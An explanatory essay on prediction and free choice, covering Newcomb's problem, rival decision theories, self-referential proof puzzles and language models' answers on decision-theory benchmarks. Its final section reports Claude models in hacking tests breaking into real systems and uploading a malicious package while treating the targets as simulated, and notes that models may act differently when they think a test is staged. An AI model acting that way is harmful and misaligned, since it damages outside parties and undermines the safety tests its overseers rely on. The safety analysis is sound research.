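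They accept that the thesis is false on some readings. There is no gap if Miss Marple's old figure still counts as her credence while she thinks, or if a person and her phone count as one agent and Siri, the phone's assistant, keeps estimating what she will do from her past behaviour. An AI agent could do something similar by asking a copy of itself for a forecast.

The reading Liu and Price defend relies on an idea from the philosopher Richard Moran. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you usually answer by considering whether it is raining, not by studying your own mind. Likewise, if the owner of a guest house asks whether you will have toast this morning, you consider whether to have toast. You could answer a question about tomorrow's breakfast by looking at your habits, but this morning the owner is asking for your order, and you are responsible for the answer. Siri may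 predict the order but isn't responsible for it, so on this view Siri is not part of the agent. While you are deciding, you can't treat a forecast based on your habits as your own view of what you will do.

This largely reconciles Levi with Joyce, who disagree mainly about whether to call a half-formed intention a belief. It is less convincing as a general account of deliberation, because people sometimes learn from someone else what they will decide and still have to make the decision.

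### Hieronymi on prediction and decision

In *Prediction and Decision* (draft of 20 April 2026), Hieronymi starts from two ways of expecting to lose a match. You might predict that you will lose because your opponent is better, or you might decide to lose on purpose. Either way you expect the same result, but for different kinds of reason. When you predict a loss, you rely on evidence that it is likely, and anyone else could ask the same question of whether you will lose. When you decide to lose, your reasons are whatever you think makes losing worthwhile, and they answer the question of whether to lose, which only you can settle.

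The question of what you will do and the question of what to do need separate answers. Hieronymi imagines neuroscientists who put a chip in your brain and convince you that they will send you for a walk at lunchtime. Predicting that you will walk does not make you walk. If the scientists want you to walk intentionally, they have to make you decide to walk, and you will decide to because something about walking seems good to you. You can keep the prediction in mind as you decide, and you might even decide to leave early because you would rather not wait for the chip to work.

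Many philosophers influenced by Kant say that prediction and decision belong to separate standpoints. Some infer that a person who is certain of an outcome cannot also decide it, at least from the same standpoint. Hieronymi gives counterexamples she calls the happy cases, in which you are certain that you will do something you also want yourself to do. You may be certain, for the same reasons your best friend is, that you will take a job or marry your partner, but you still have to decide, and it would be unreasonable not to.

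She explains these cases by separating certainty from imperviousness. An outcome is impervious if nothing you decide will affect it.

| | Depends on your decision | Impervious to your decision |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | You will take the job you want | You will die one day |
| Uncertain | You may order red or white wine | You have a 30% chance of developing an inherited illness |

Deliberating about whether to bring about anything in the right-hand column is usually pointless, even when the outcome is uncertain, as with the illness. You can only plan around it. The job is in the left-hand column. You are certain of that outcome partly because you are certain of your decision, so it would be absurd to do nothing, as if the decision made no difference.

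Hieronymi looks for cases in which your certainty about what you will do comes from something other than a decision. She does this to answer a possible objection, that if you are certain you will take the job, you have already decided to take it. Suppose your best friend is confident that you will adopt a child, and you trust her judgment enough to be confident too. You have not decided, because you don't yet see the reasons as she expects you to. As you come to see them that way, you don't need to suspend your belief in her prediction. If anything, you become more convinced that she knows you well.

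In a more fanciful case, you pay the neuroscientists to make sure you decide to take a walk every morning at 7:30. One cold morning you decide to stay on the couch, though you remain confident that they will somehow change your mind. At 7:30 you think "eh, fine" and go. Hieronymi sees no reason why your confidence had to lapse at any point. This example is weaker than the one about the friend, who foresees your decision without causing it, because a critic can say that you would take the walk whatever you might have decided without the chip.

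The opponent can also argue that deciding requires two possible futures, and that nobody can regard the future as both open and certain. Hieronymi agrees that someone who decides is answering a question that could be answered yes or no. But she points out that people settle whether two times two is four without seriously considering that it might not be. The future has to be open only in the sense that it depends on the decision.

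This is a better test of what counts as an option than Levi's, because it explains why the person with the inherited illness has nothing to decide despite being uncertain. It also answers step 2 of the objection from predictability, the claim that a successful prediction leaves the system only one open option. To show that the system had no choice, a predictor would have to show that the outcome would have been the same whatever the system decided, and being certain of the outcome doesn't show that.

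### When the forecast is unwelcome

Philosophers more often discuss unhappy cases like that of Professor Procrastinate, who has good reason to write a review but predicts that he won't. Hieronymi thinks the trouble is the mismatch between what he has reason to do and what his evidence suggests he will do, not the prediction itself. He could change the prediction by making a side bet that gives him an incentive to finish the review, or he could decline the invitation to write it.

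Some uses of a forecast are still objectionable. White describes Pierre, who expects to betray a friend's secret sooner or later, and so tells it now to impress a popular crowd. In a variation, Pierre tells it now because he would otherwise let it out later, when it would do much more harm. White condemns only the first Pierre, because that Pierre uses his expected disloyalty to gain something that a loyal friend would have to give up. Hieronymi agrees, and adds that neither Pierre deceives himself about his part in the decision.

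Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, follows the philosopher Berislav Marušić in comparing two would-be marathon runners. One has kept about 30% of her past exercise resolutions. The other is sure to train but has only a 30% chance of winning a place in the race by lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both. But the first runner would be wrong to treat her training as a lottery, because whether she keeps training is up to her. Vavova concludes that deliberation complicates prediction but does not rule it out. The first runner's poor record gives her good reason to find a training partner, but not to wait and see whether she trains.

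Vavova also holds that the bookmaker disregards the runner's agency, but harmlessly, because he only wants to know what will happen. Hájek disagrees, and asks why an onlooker who predicts someone's choice must see her as a mere object, when he may well make the prediction by imagining himself in her place. Even if Vavova is right, the bookmaker has only left the runner's agency out of his calculation, and she still has to decide whether to train.

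### The five-and-ten problem

Foreseeing its own choice can cause a more serious problem for a computer program. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a program that can take either $5 or $10 and is designed to get as much money as possible. It has access to its own code and to the rule of its world, which is that it gets whatever it takes. Before acting, it searches for proofs about what it would get from each choice. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 leads to more money than taking the $10, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

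Such a proof might exist, although it seems impossible. Consider the sentence P: "If the program takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0."

1. Suppose there is a proof of P.
2. If the program searches for long enough, it will find the proof and take the $5, since 5 is more than 0.
3. It will then get $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. It will not take the $10, so the second half is true as well. In formal logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false, whatever Y may be.
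5. So if there is a proof of P, then P is true. The program can prove this by examining its own code.
6. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true" can also prove P.
7. So there is a proof of P. The program finds it and takes the $5.

The program rejects the $10 because it has proved that taking it would pay nothing, and what it proved is true only because the program rejects the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The reasoning is valid and everything the program has proved is true, so thinking for longer would not reveal a mistake.

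An agent that is certain it won't take the $10 also can't use the usual formula to calculate the probability of a result if it does take it. The formula divides the probability of the action and result together by the probability of the action, so the agent would be dividing zero by zero. Hájek would avoid this by treating conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them by division. The conditional probability can then have a value, but the agent still needs a way to find the right one.

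People don't seem to have this difficulty. Someone who knows she will take the $10 may think she would have to be blind to take the $5, but she still sees that taking it would get her only $5. Demski and Garrabrant do not expect intelligent machines to fail at such an easy choice. They use the example to show that nobody has a satisfactory formal account of how an agent that can reason about itself should evaluate actions it will not take.

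The fault also doesn't depend on a program reasoning about itself. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, by Soares and Fallenstein, considers a procedure that searches for the best action available to another program. The actions High, Medium and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1, and the other program always picks Low. The procedure can prove that this program doesn't pick Medium, so it can also prove "if the program picks Medium, it gets 3". If the procedure considers Medium before High, it will report that Medium is best. It predicts the other program perfectly, but it errs because it uses logical implication to work out what would happen if that program acted differently. An engineer could avoid the error by substituting a program that picks Medium and seeing that it gets 2.

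### Acting against any proof

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen 2014) analyses a repair that Vladimir Nesov proposed. Before comparing payoffs, the program checks whether it can prove that it will not take some action. If it finds such a proof, it takes that action at once, which researchers call playing chicken with the universe. The program thus treats proofs about itself much as Bob treats announced forecasts.

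Suppose there were a proof that the program will not take the $10. The program would find it and take the $10, so the proof's conclusion would be false. If the program's logic proves only truths, no such proof exists, and neither does the spurious proof that depends on it. That leaves the genuine proofs that taking the $5 pays 5 and taking the $10 pays 10, so the program takes the $10.

Benson-Tilsen proves that simple programs of this kind have no better method. They know the fixed order in which they look for proofs of possible payoffs, and they keep the first payoff they can prove for each action. The only order that guarantees the best result begins, for every action, with a payoff at least as high as any possible payoff. If the program could prove it wouldn't take an action, that action would then look as good as any action could, so this order has the same effect as Nesov's check.

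The drawback is that the program has to undermine its own self-knowledge. It can never prove that it won't take the $5, although this is true. Benson-Tilsen can work this out because he assumes that the program's logic is sound, which the program cannot prove for itself. So an observer can predict the program's choice, and the program chooses well partly because it cannot make the same prediction. Benson-Tilsen also finds it unclear whether a program that could edit its own code would keep the check, and he doubts that the method extends neatly to programs that reason with probabilities.

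*two issues with playing chicken with the universe*, a post on LessWrong, objects that a program might prove something closely connected with its choice rather than the choice itself. Suppose the program always pictures only the number of dollars it is about to take. It could prove that it will picture a 5, and that if it takes the $10 it will picture a 10. Taking the $10 would then imply a contradiction, so the program could prove that taking it leads to any payoff at all. But the same facts prove that the program will not take the $10, so a program that checked every proof would find this one and take the $10. The objection therefore works only against programs that check a limited number of proofs, which includes any we could run.

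Another approach is to make the program uncertain about what it will do. Demski and Garrabrant warn that some kinds of uncertainty don't help. A robot that almost always turns left might believe that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It would then expect a right turn to go badly, and might always turn left for that reason alone.

They prefer to have the program occasionally try each action at moments it cannot foresee, so that it learns from experience what each action leads to. But the program can learn the wrong lesson this way. They imagine a program applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. A single random theft might go unpunished, because the interviewer could not foresee it or would dismiss it as an anomaly. If the program concluded that stealing was worthwhile and made it a policy, the interviewer would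 see this in the code and hire someone else.

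## What should an agent do when its choice has already been predicted?

The interviewer who reads the security guard program's code predicts whether it will steal, and he hires or rejects it on that basis before it can steal anything. Philosophers have argued about a simpler case of this kind since 1969, when Robert Nozick published a puzzle he credited to the physicist William Newcomb.

### The two boxes

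In Newcomb's problem, a participant sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. She can take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Before she chooses, a predictor studies her. It puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicts that she will one-box, and otherwise leaves that box empty. She knows these rules and knows that the predictor is usually right, but she doesn't know what it predicted.

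Let p be the probability that the predictor is right, whichever choice she makes. The average amount that people receive after each choice is:

one box: p × 1,000,000

both boxes: 1,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000,000

The two are equal when 2,000,000 × p = 1,001,000, so when p = 0.5005.

| Accuracy of the predictor | Average for one box | Average for both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
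| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 0.6 | $600,000 | $401,000 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 |

On these figures, the participant should take one box even if the predictor is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. The accuracy required depends on the ratio of the two sums, and rises to 0.55 if the opaque box can hold only ten times as much as the transparent one.

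The argument for taking both boxes doesn't depend on p. By the time the participant chooses, the opaque box is either full or empty. If it is full, she gets $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by taking one. If it is empty, she gets $1,000 by taking both and nothing by taking one. She is $1,000 better off with both boxes in either case, so philosophers say two-boxing dominates one-boxing.

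Nozick found that most people thought the answer was obvious but split almost evenly over what it was. He favoured taking both boxes, and presumed that everyone would do so if the predictor were right only 60% of the time. But Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, thinks many people would still take only one.

### What each theory holds fixed

To compare two options, the participant has to imagine taking each one and decide which facts to hold fixed as she does so. Three theories of rational choice differ on which facts those are.

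Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she evaluates each option by what she should expect if she learns that she has taken it. She holds fixed only what she already knows and revises everything else, as she would on hearing news. One-boxing would be good news about the contents of the opaque box, so she should take one box whenever p is above 0.5005.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent holds fixed everything her act cannot cause. The predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, so she must assume the same contents whichever option she considers. She should therefore take both boxes, however accurate the predictor is.

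Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT) in 2017. Under FDT, an agent treats her decision as the output of a procedure and chooses the output that would have the best results. When she compares outputs, she holds fixed everything that doesn't depend on them. If the predictor worked out her choice by going through the same procedure, its prediction also depends on the output. She should therefore imagine the prediction changing along with her choice, although neither causes the other, and take one box.

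EDT and FDT agree here for different reasons, but they disagree about the smoking lesion problem, in which someone who enjoys smoking must decide whether to smoke. Smoking is harmless in this problem, but a gene makes people likely both to smoke and to develop cancer. *Every Major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, a post from early 2026, explains that any correlation between an act and an outcome matters in EDT, while only correlations that run through the decision procedure matter in FDT.

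| Theory | What stays fixed when the agent imagines acting otherwise | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Only what she already knows | One box | Don't smoke (disputed) |
| CDT | Everything her act doesn't cause | Both boxes | Smoke |
| FDT | Everything that doesn't depend on her decision procedure | One box, if the predictor models that procedure | Smoke |

Some defenders of EDT would also smoke. They argue that a person who already feels the craving learns nothing more about her genes by giving in to it.

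What the participant already knows can also change the answer to Newcomb's problem. Neal discusses a story in which a game-show predictor asks a philosophy student only whether she is one. Her classmates have been scoffing at a contestant who took one box. Before she has decided, she can infer that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes, and therefore that her opaque box is empty. Even on EDT, she should then take both. Neal concludes that the puzzle arises only if, for either choice, nothing the participant knows about herself affects how accurate she should think the predictor is.

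Some writers think one-boxers and two-boxers are solving different problems. *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2009) argues that the story can describe a game in which the prediction depends on the choice, or one in which the participant chooses independently of the prediction, but not both. Replying to a later version of this argument, Neal points out that the second game leaves out the predictor's skill, without which there is no puzzle. The prediction can be correlated with the choice without being an effect of it. *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (2014) regards both camps as rational. One-boxers assume that the prediction would have been different if the participant had chosen differently, and two-boxers assume that it would have been the same.

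On all three theories, the participant has a decision to make, and the predictor's record is one of the facts she uses to make it. The theories differ on what her choice determines. On CDT, it determines only whether she gets the extra $1,000. On FDT, it also determines what the predictor expected. On EDT, it need not determine anything about the opaque box, because it only has to be evidence of what is inside.

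### Is there still a choice to make?

Someone who accepts the objection from predictability would say that the theories all answer an empty question. If the predictor is perfect, the participant will do what it predicted, so there is no point in asking what she should do. According to Neal, the philosopher J. L. Mackie took this view in 1977, calling the question "idle" if a person's earlier character determines her choice, though he was less strict about imperfect predictors. Wolfgang Spohn, who also argued that deliberating agents have no option-credences, suggested in 2011 that the participant has in effect decided before the prediction, even if she has never heard of the problem. On his account, when she thinks about the problem later, she only discovers the view she already had.

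Neal replies that people can reconsider a view and reach quite a different conclusion. They can, but a perfect predictor would have foreseen that too. A better reply uses Hieronymi's test of whether the outcome depends on the decision. Whether the participant leaves with the $1,000 in the transparent box depends on her decision, however well the predictor knows her. Even a two-boxer who thinks that nothing can now change what is in the opaque box agrees with this.

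A perfect predictor makes the one-boxers' case more striking, since nobody leaves with $1,001,000 or with nothing. Two-boxers can answer that everyone who left with $1,000 had an empty opaque box and could not have done better. Neal doesn't discuss perfect predictors, because he can't see how a participant could be certain of facing one.

If both boxes are transparent, no predictor can be right about everyone. A participant who takes both boxes when the million is there and only one when it is missing makes either prediction false, as Bob did with the button, while a participant who does the reverse makes either prediction true.

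The participant could also toss a coin. Nozick ruled this out by stipulating that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who chooses at random, which Neal finds as arbitrary as penalising people who think about logarithms. In Neal's example, half of the participants take one box with a probability of 0.8 and the other half with a probability of 0.2. A predictor that can tell the two groups apart, but cannot foresee how any randomising device will come out, is right 80% of the time. Yet a participant who has settled on 0.8 can work out that the predictor expected her to take one box and put the million in it. The million is there whatever her device shows, so the predictor's 80% accuracy is little guide to what her own box contains.

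### What to do and what kind of agent to be

Other critics accept that the participant has a choice, but think one-boxers address which disposition she should want rather than which choice she should make. Before the predictor examines her, she has good reason to want to be a one-boxer, because one-boxers usually leave with a million dollars. According to CDT, if she could take a pill beforehand that would make her leave the $1,000 behind, she should take it, because it would cause the predictor to fill the box. If she has not taken one, she should take both boxes. On this view, the predictor rewards a disposition, and a disposition to make bad choices can be useful.

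The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raised this point against FDT in 2018 with a case of blackmail. A man has a secret, and he would be better off paying for silence than being exposed. If blackmailers could foresee that he would refuse to pay, they would leave him alone, so on FDT he should refuse, even after a blackmailer has threatened him. Schwarz agrees that it is useful to be known as someone who refuses, but thinks that a man already being threatened makes things worse for himself by refusing. A defender of FDT can reply that when blackmailers predict well, the policy of refusing protects him only if he really would refuse when threatened, even if that meant exposure.

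Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that philosophers often declare one theory better than another without defining "better". He proposes a definition based on a policy-maker who could get a whole population to follow a single theory, perhaps by teaching it in schools, and who wants the highest average payoff. Write x for the small sum and z for the large one:

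average payoff = x × (share who take both) + z × (1 − share whom the predictor expects to take both)

If everyone follows CDT, they all take both boxes and collect x, whereas if everyone follows EDT and the predictor is accurate enough, nobody takes both boxes or collects x. So CDT has the higher average payoff only if switching the population from EDT to CDT raises the share of "both boxes" predictions by less than x/z. When x is $1,000 and z is $1,000,000, this threshold is a tenth of a percentage point.

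This quantity differs from the predictor's accuracy. A predictor that uses only age, sex and education could be quite accurate in a population where these correlate with people's views on decision theory. If a policy-maker then converted everyone to CDT, the predictions wouldn't change, because nobody's age, sex or education would, so each person would gain $1,000 by taking both boxes. But a predictor that measures eye movements or brain activity may detect the conversion and leave the opaque boxes empty. Sjölander also proves that CDT does at least as well as EDT whenever people's beliefs about the population are correct and their theory affects their payoff only through their acts. Newcomb's problem can break the second condition, because the predictor may react to the theory itself. He doesn't analyse FDT separately, but his formula gives the same payoff to any theory that makes everyone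 take one box, provided the predictor treats the theories alike.

A two-boxer can accept all of this, since what a government should teach differs from what one participant should do once the boxes are in front of her. But AI developers are in the government's position, because they shape how a system makes decisions before anyone predicts its choices, and the same training affects every copy.

### Which procedure is the predictor modelling?

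FDT works only if there is a fact about whether the predictor and the participant reason by the same procedure. The philosopher William MacAskill argued in 2019 that there often isn't one. He imagined an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and vice versa. If the sign means "negative" abroad, as it does here, the foreign calculator works out each answer and then flips its sign. If it means "positive" there, the two calculators compute the same thing. The circuits don't determine which description is right, so MacAskill concluded that whether two machines run the same algorithm depends partly on how people interpret them.

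This difficulty is serious when the predictor uses a rough model of the participant, but much less serious when it uses an exact copy, because any interpretation that fits the original also fits the copy.

MacAskill also pointed out that a predictor can be accurate without modelling anyone's reasoning. If Scots mostly took one box and the English mostly took both, a predictor could go by nationality. Its prediction would then not depend on the participant's decision procedure, so on FDT she should take both boxes, whereas the theory's supporters expect the answer in Newcomb's problem to be one box.

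Neal treats the predictor's method as central to the puzzle. Neal thinks real people could face such a predictor, while Arif Ahmed had called the puzzle a "science-fictional situation" that no one will ever face. Groups of people differ on average in almost everything, even how much they like popcorn, so they surely differ in how often they take one box. A predictor with enough data could sort participants into categories, such as college graduates with high blood pressure, and predict the more common choice in each. EDT and CDT would conflict even if the predictor were right only slightly more than half the time. Neal argues that in such a case it is rational to take both boxes, since the participant's choice doesn't affect the statistics or the contents of the box.

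Neal thinks that a nearly perfect predictor, by contrast, could succeed only by simulating the participant's thoughts. On a functionalist view of consciousness, which holds that anything that works like a mind has experiences, the simulated participant would be conscious and could not tell that she was not the real one. A participant's choice might therefore cause the predictor to fill the box, and CDT then recommends one-boxing too. Neal concludes that CDT gives the right answer in both cases.

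His argument about categories is persuasive. It also explains why intuitions conflict, because some people picture a nearly infallible predictor while others picture a good statistician. The argument about simulation depends on a disputed view of consciousness. If a participant is sure that no simulation could have her experiences, she would also be sure that she is the real one, and under CDT she would still take both boxes.

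Neal restricts the standard problem to human participants and considers a predictor that simulates them far-fetched. But the developer of a language model can simulate it by running a copy, which is ordinary engineering.

### How language models answer

In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues published a collection of multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems. Capability questions have correct answers, such as what CDT recommends in a given case. Attitude questions ask what the model itself favours where the theories disagree. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) quotes one of each. In the capability question, Alice is about to play the version with two transparent boxes and can buy a sleep mask. If she wears it, she won't see whether the million is there, which turns the game back into the standard one. In the attitude question, two exact copies of an agent play a prisoner's dilemma,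 a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

In the 2024 study, models that did better on the capability questions were also more likely to side with EDT on the attitude questions. The collection has since become a benchmark called DTBench, with 407 capability questions and 130 attitude questions. According to the research group Epoch AI, random guessing would score 40% on the capability questions. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98% of them right, so the leading models can now reliably identify what each theory recommends.

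In informal tests on Newcomb's problem itself, every model tested has chosen one box. jacktlab reported this result in *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* in June 2025, but warned that the reasons a model gives may not be the ones that produced its answer. *Every Major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* repeated the test in early 2026 with seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, and found the same. By contrast, two-boxing was the most popular answer among professional philosophers in a 2020 survey, favoured by 39%.

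The post then replaced the million with $1,001. With that change, one-boxing has the higher average payoff only if the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time. At 99% accuracy, a participant gets about $991 on average from one box and $1,010 from both. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two boxes. Grok made the same calculation and still took one, which is hard to justify on EDT. All the models that answered the smoking lesion question chose to smoke, and these answers together fit FDT better than either of its rivals. But the test used only a few conversations with each model, and the post suggests that the models may just have picked up the views of people who write about decision theory online.

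Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 provides more systematic evidence. Anthropic's models showed the same link between capability and agreement with EDT, and both rose when the models had more computation for reasoning. Anthropic also read Mythos 5's written reasoning and found 102 cases in which the model worked out what FDT or a close relative would recommend. In 90 of them, Mythos 5 concluded that FDT and EDT agreed, and it always chose their shared answer. In the other 12, it thought that FDT agreed with CDT instead, and it followed FDT in 10. Mythos 5 therefore chose the answer it thought FDT recommended in 100 of the 102 cases, so its apparent preference for EDT seems to result mostly from how often the two theories agree.

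One of the 12 was a puzzle called XOR blackmail. A perfect predictor sends a company a letter demanding $100 million, but only if either there is no scandal and it expects the company to pay, or there is a scandal and it expects the company to refuse. A scandal costs $150 million. Once the letter has arrived, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, so on EDT the company should pay, even though paying doesn't prevent scandals. If the chance of a scandal is 10%, a company that always refuses loses $15 million on average. One that always pays loses $105 million, because it also pays $100 million in the 90% of cases without a scandal. Mythos 5 refused, but it also recognised the puzzle, named the paper by Yudkowsky and Soares that it comes from, and noted the expected answer. Its answer may therefore reflect what it has read more than what it would do with a company's money.

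Some attitude questions are also poor measures of attitude. In an example from *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, an AI assistant notices that a program it is checking will learn to behave as CDT recommends, and the question is whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Claude Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times. That answer counts as siding with CDT, but a supporter of EDT could easily give it too.

Training can also change which choice a model tends to make. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues about programs that learn the value of each action from experience. If the environment reacts to the program's policy, such a program can settle only on a policy that still looks best to an agent already following it. It can't settle on one-boxing, because a program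 that always takes one box finds it full and gets $1,000 more whenever it experiments with taking both. It can settle on two-boxing, since the opaque box is then empty and taking it alone earns nothing. Aryal and colleagues built a learner that compares whole policies by their worst-case results, and in Newcomb's problem it chose the better policy, one-boxing.

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* describes a related effect in a real language model. Kimi K2.6 played prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Two cooperators got 1 point each, and two defectors got nothing. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector got 2 points and the cooperator lost 1. Training made an answer more likely if it scored above the average for its group. Defecting scores one point more than cooperating against any given opponent, so training favoured defection, even though cooperators playing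 each other score more than defectors playing each other.

After training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct theory. On the attitude questions in DTBench, 24 answers changed from EDT to CDT and 2 changed the other way. Asked whether it is irrational to cooperate with a copy of oneself, the model answered yes in 0 of 20 trials before training and 18 of 20 afterwards. The experimenters used a simplified set-up to make the effect easy to detect, and they do not know how strong it would be in the more varied training that commercial models receive. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had not been through this experiment, each named FDT as the correct theory in all 100 trials.

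## What happens when one program predicts another by running or reading it?

Kimi K2.6 played its prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Running a program reproduces its decision, so anyone could have predicted Kimi's choices by running another copy first. A program can also predict another by reading its code and working out what it must do. If two programs read each other's code, each can respond to the other before either has acted.

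### A prediction that contains the choice

Suppose a developer runs an exact copy of an agent to find out whether the agent will delete a shared file. The copy writes out the same reasoning, compares the same options and issues the same command. If the original makes a choice when it does this, so does the copy. In that case, the developer predicts the original's choice by having the copy go through the same process of choosing first.

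A critic who thinks that language models never choose can reply that the copy doesn't choose either. That may be true, but the critic needs a reason that doesn't depend on prediction, because it must also apply to a model that nobody has copied.

Aaronson argues that a reliable predictor of a human being would also need a detailed copy of the whole person, because people can base a decision on anything, such as whether a childhood friend's name has an even number of letters. Neal adds that the predictor would have to simulate the room too, since a pencil breaking during a calculation might change a participant's mind. If the participant is a program in an artificial environment, the predictor can easily copy the surroundings as well.

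### Am I the copy?

Neal argued in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006) that a participant in Newcomb's problem who might be the predictor's simulation should take one box. If she is the simulation, taking one box gains the real participant $1,000,000, and if she is the real participant, it costs her $1,000.

Let s be the probability she gives to being the simulation. The average gain from taking one box instead of two is:

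s × 1,000,000 − (1 − s) × 1,000

When s is one half, the gain is $499,500. It is positive whenever s is more than 1 in 1,001, so she doesn't have to think she is probably the simulation.

The calculation depends on a simulated participant caring what happens to the real one, although the predictor will presumably switch her off within minutes. Neal replies that it would be bizarre for her not to care about someone whose thoughts are nearly identical to hers, especially when she might be that person. He also suggested in 2006, more simply, that the participant may have planned to give the money to charity. I find this more convincing, since a simulation has as much reason as anyone to want a good charity to have a million dollars.

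The argument doesn't cover predictors that copy nothing, such as one based on age or blood pressure. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, suggest that a participant might identify with the prediction anyway if it is sure to match her act. That is hard to accept for a crude predictor, because a participant who is wondering about her situation can tell that she isn't a record of someone's age or blood pressure.

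Their mathematics doesn't depend on that suggestion. They model a predictor that is right 75% of the time as one that tosses a coin. On heads it fills the box at random, and on tails it simulates the participant and follows her choice. If she gives heads and tails equal weight, her chance of being the simulation is a quarter, because on tails there are two of her, one real and one simulated. If she gives equal weight to every participant who might exist, it is a third. Either way, she should take one box. Cooper and colleagues prove that beliefs about whether one is the simulation can reconcile causal decision theory with the policy that would have looked best in advance, if the predictor's behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's policy. When the predictor's behaviour jumps, as Bob's response to forecasts did at 50%, in some cases no reasonable beliefs of this kind work.

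With software, even the number of participants may be unclear. Neal asks whether an AI and its duplicate, running in identical environments on two computers, are two conscious beings or one. If they are two, he wonders whether a single computer that performs every operation twice to catch hardware errors also produces two. A program that couldn't answer these questions might have no sensible value for s. It could still reason that every run will give the same output, and that the real run will collect $1,000,000 if the output is "one box" and $1,000 if it is "both". Functional decision theory reaches its answer this way, without requiring the program to guess which run it is.

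### A predictor that plays characters

A language model is itself first trained to predict how texts continue, and to predict a character's next words, it has to write them. *Simulators* (2022), by the pseudonymous writer janus, compares such a model to the laws of physics and its characters to things governed by those laws. A model can continue a conversation between a murderer and a detective without being on either side.

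Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds took a similar view in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023). They describe a game of twenty questions in which the model has supposedly thought of an object. If the player gives up, the model names an object that fits its earlier answers. If the player then regenerates that reply, the model may name a different object that also fits. A human player would have picked an object at the start, but the model had only narrowed down the possibilities.

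On this view, the goals in a text belong to the character. Opponents can point out that developers train the predictor further before releasing it, partly by rewarding results, and that this could produce goals that persist whatever character the model plays. The question is partly empirical. It makes sense to ascribe an aim to the character if the aim disappears when someone rewrites the instructions to describe a different character, but more sense to ascribe it to the model if the model pursues it both as a pirate and as a tutor.

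People affected by the model's actions may not care which answer is right. Shanahan and colleagues warn that a model playing a character with a motive to cause harm can cause real harm if it has access to tools such as email. Whichever answer is right, a forecaster would also need to know the character's goals, because those goals explain what the system will do next.

### Safety tests as simulations

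Before releasing a model, developers run it in staged settings and watch what it does. These tests predict by simulation, using the model's real weights in imitation surroundings. They can mislead because a small difference in the surroundings may change the model's choice, which is the same reason Neal wanted to simulate the pencil. For example, the model may choose differently if it thinks the setting is staged.

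In *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models were wrong about this or about whether their targets belonged to an exercise. The models were taking hacking tests whose instructions said they had no internet access. A misconfiguration gave them access, and they broke into real systems. Claude Mythos 5, for example, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside machines installed it.

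In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 interpreted what it saw as part of a simulation at 72% of its steps, clearly recognised signs of the real internet at 1%, and did not address the question at the rest. Anthropic then showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. So the model could recognise evidence of real systems, but rarely did so in the middle of a long task.

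Anthropic also edited the record and reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the upload. Given stronger evidence that the internet was real, Mythos 5 wrote that it might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but the model still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs. Telling the model outright that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, but in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated route instead.

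In July, Anthropic said Claude carried out the attacks because it believed the targets were part of the simulation. Anthropic now thinks it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' own statements. The other cases also make a single explanation less likely. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and assumed it had permission. An unreleased research model's behaviour did depend on what it wrote about the setting. In reruns from late in its attack, the model always backed off when Anthropic began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real, and never when the statement described a simulation.

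In Newcomb's problem, a participant who cannot tell whether she is the copy gives weight to both possibilities, and even a 1% chance of being the copy is reason enough to leave the $1,000 behind. Mythos 5 was poor at weighing the possibility that its target was real. When researchers interrupted one rerun to ask, it put the chance at 5%. When they asked why it was continuing, it called the figure a "lazy hedge", lowered it to 1 or 2% at most, and gave reasons to carry on. If an attack could do serious damage, a 1% chance that the target is real may also be reason enough to stop.

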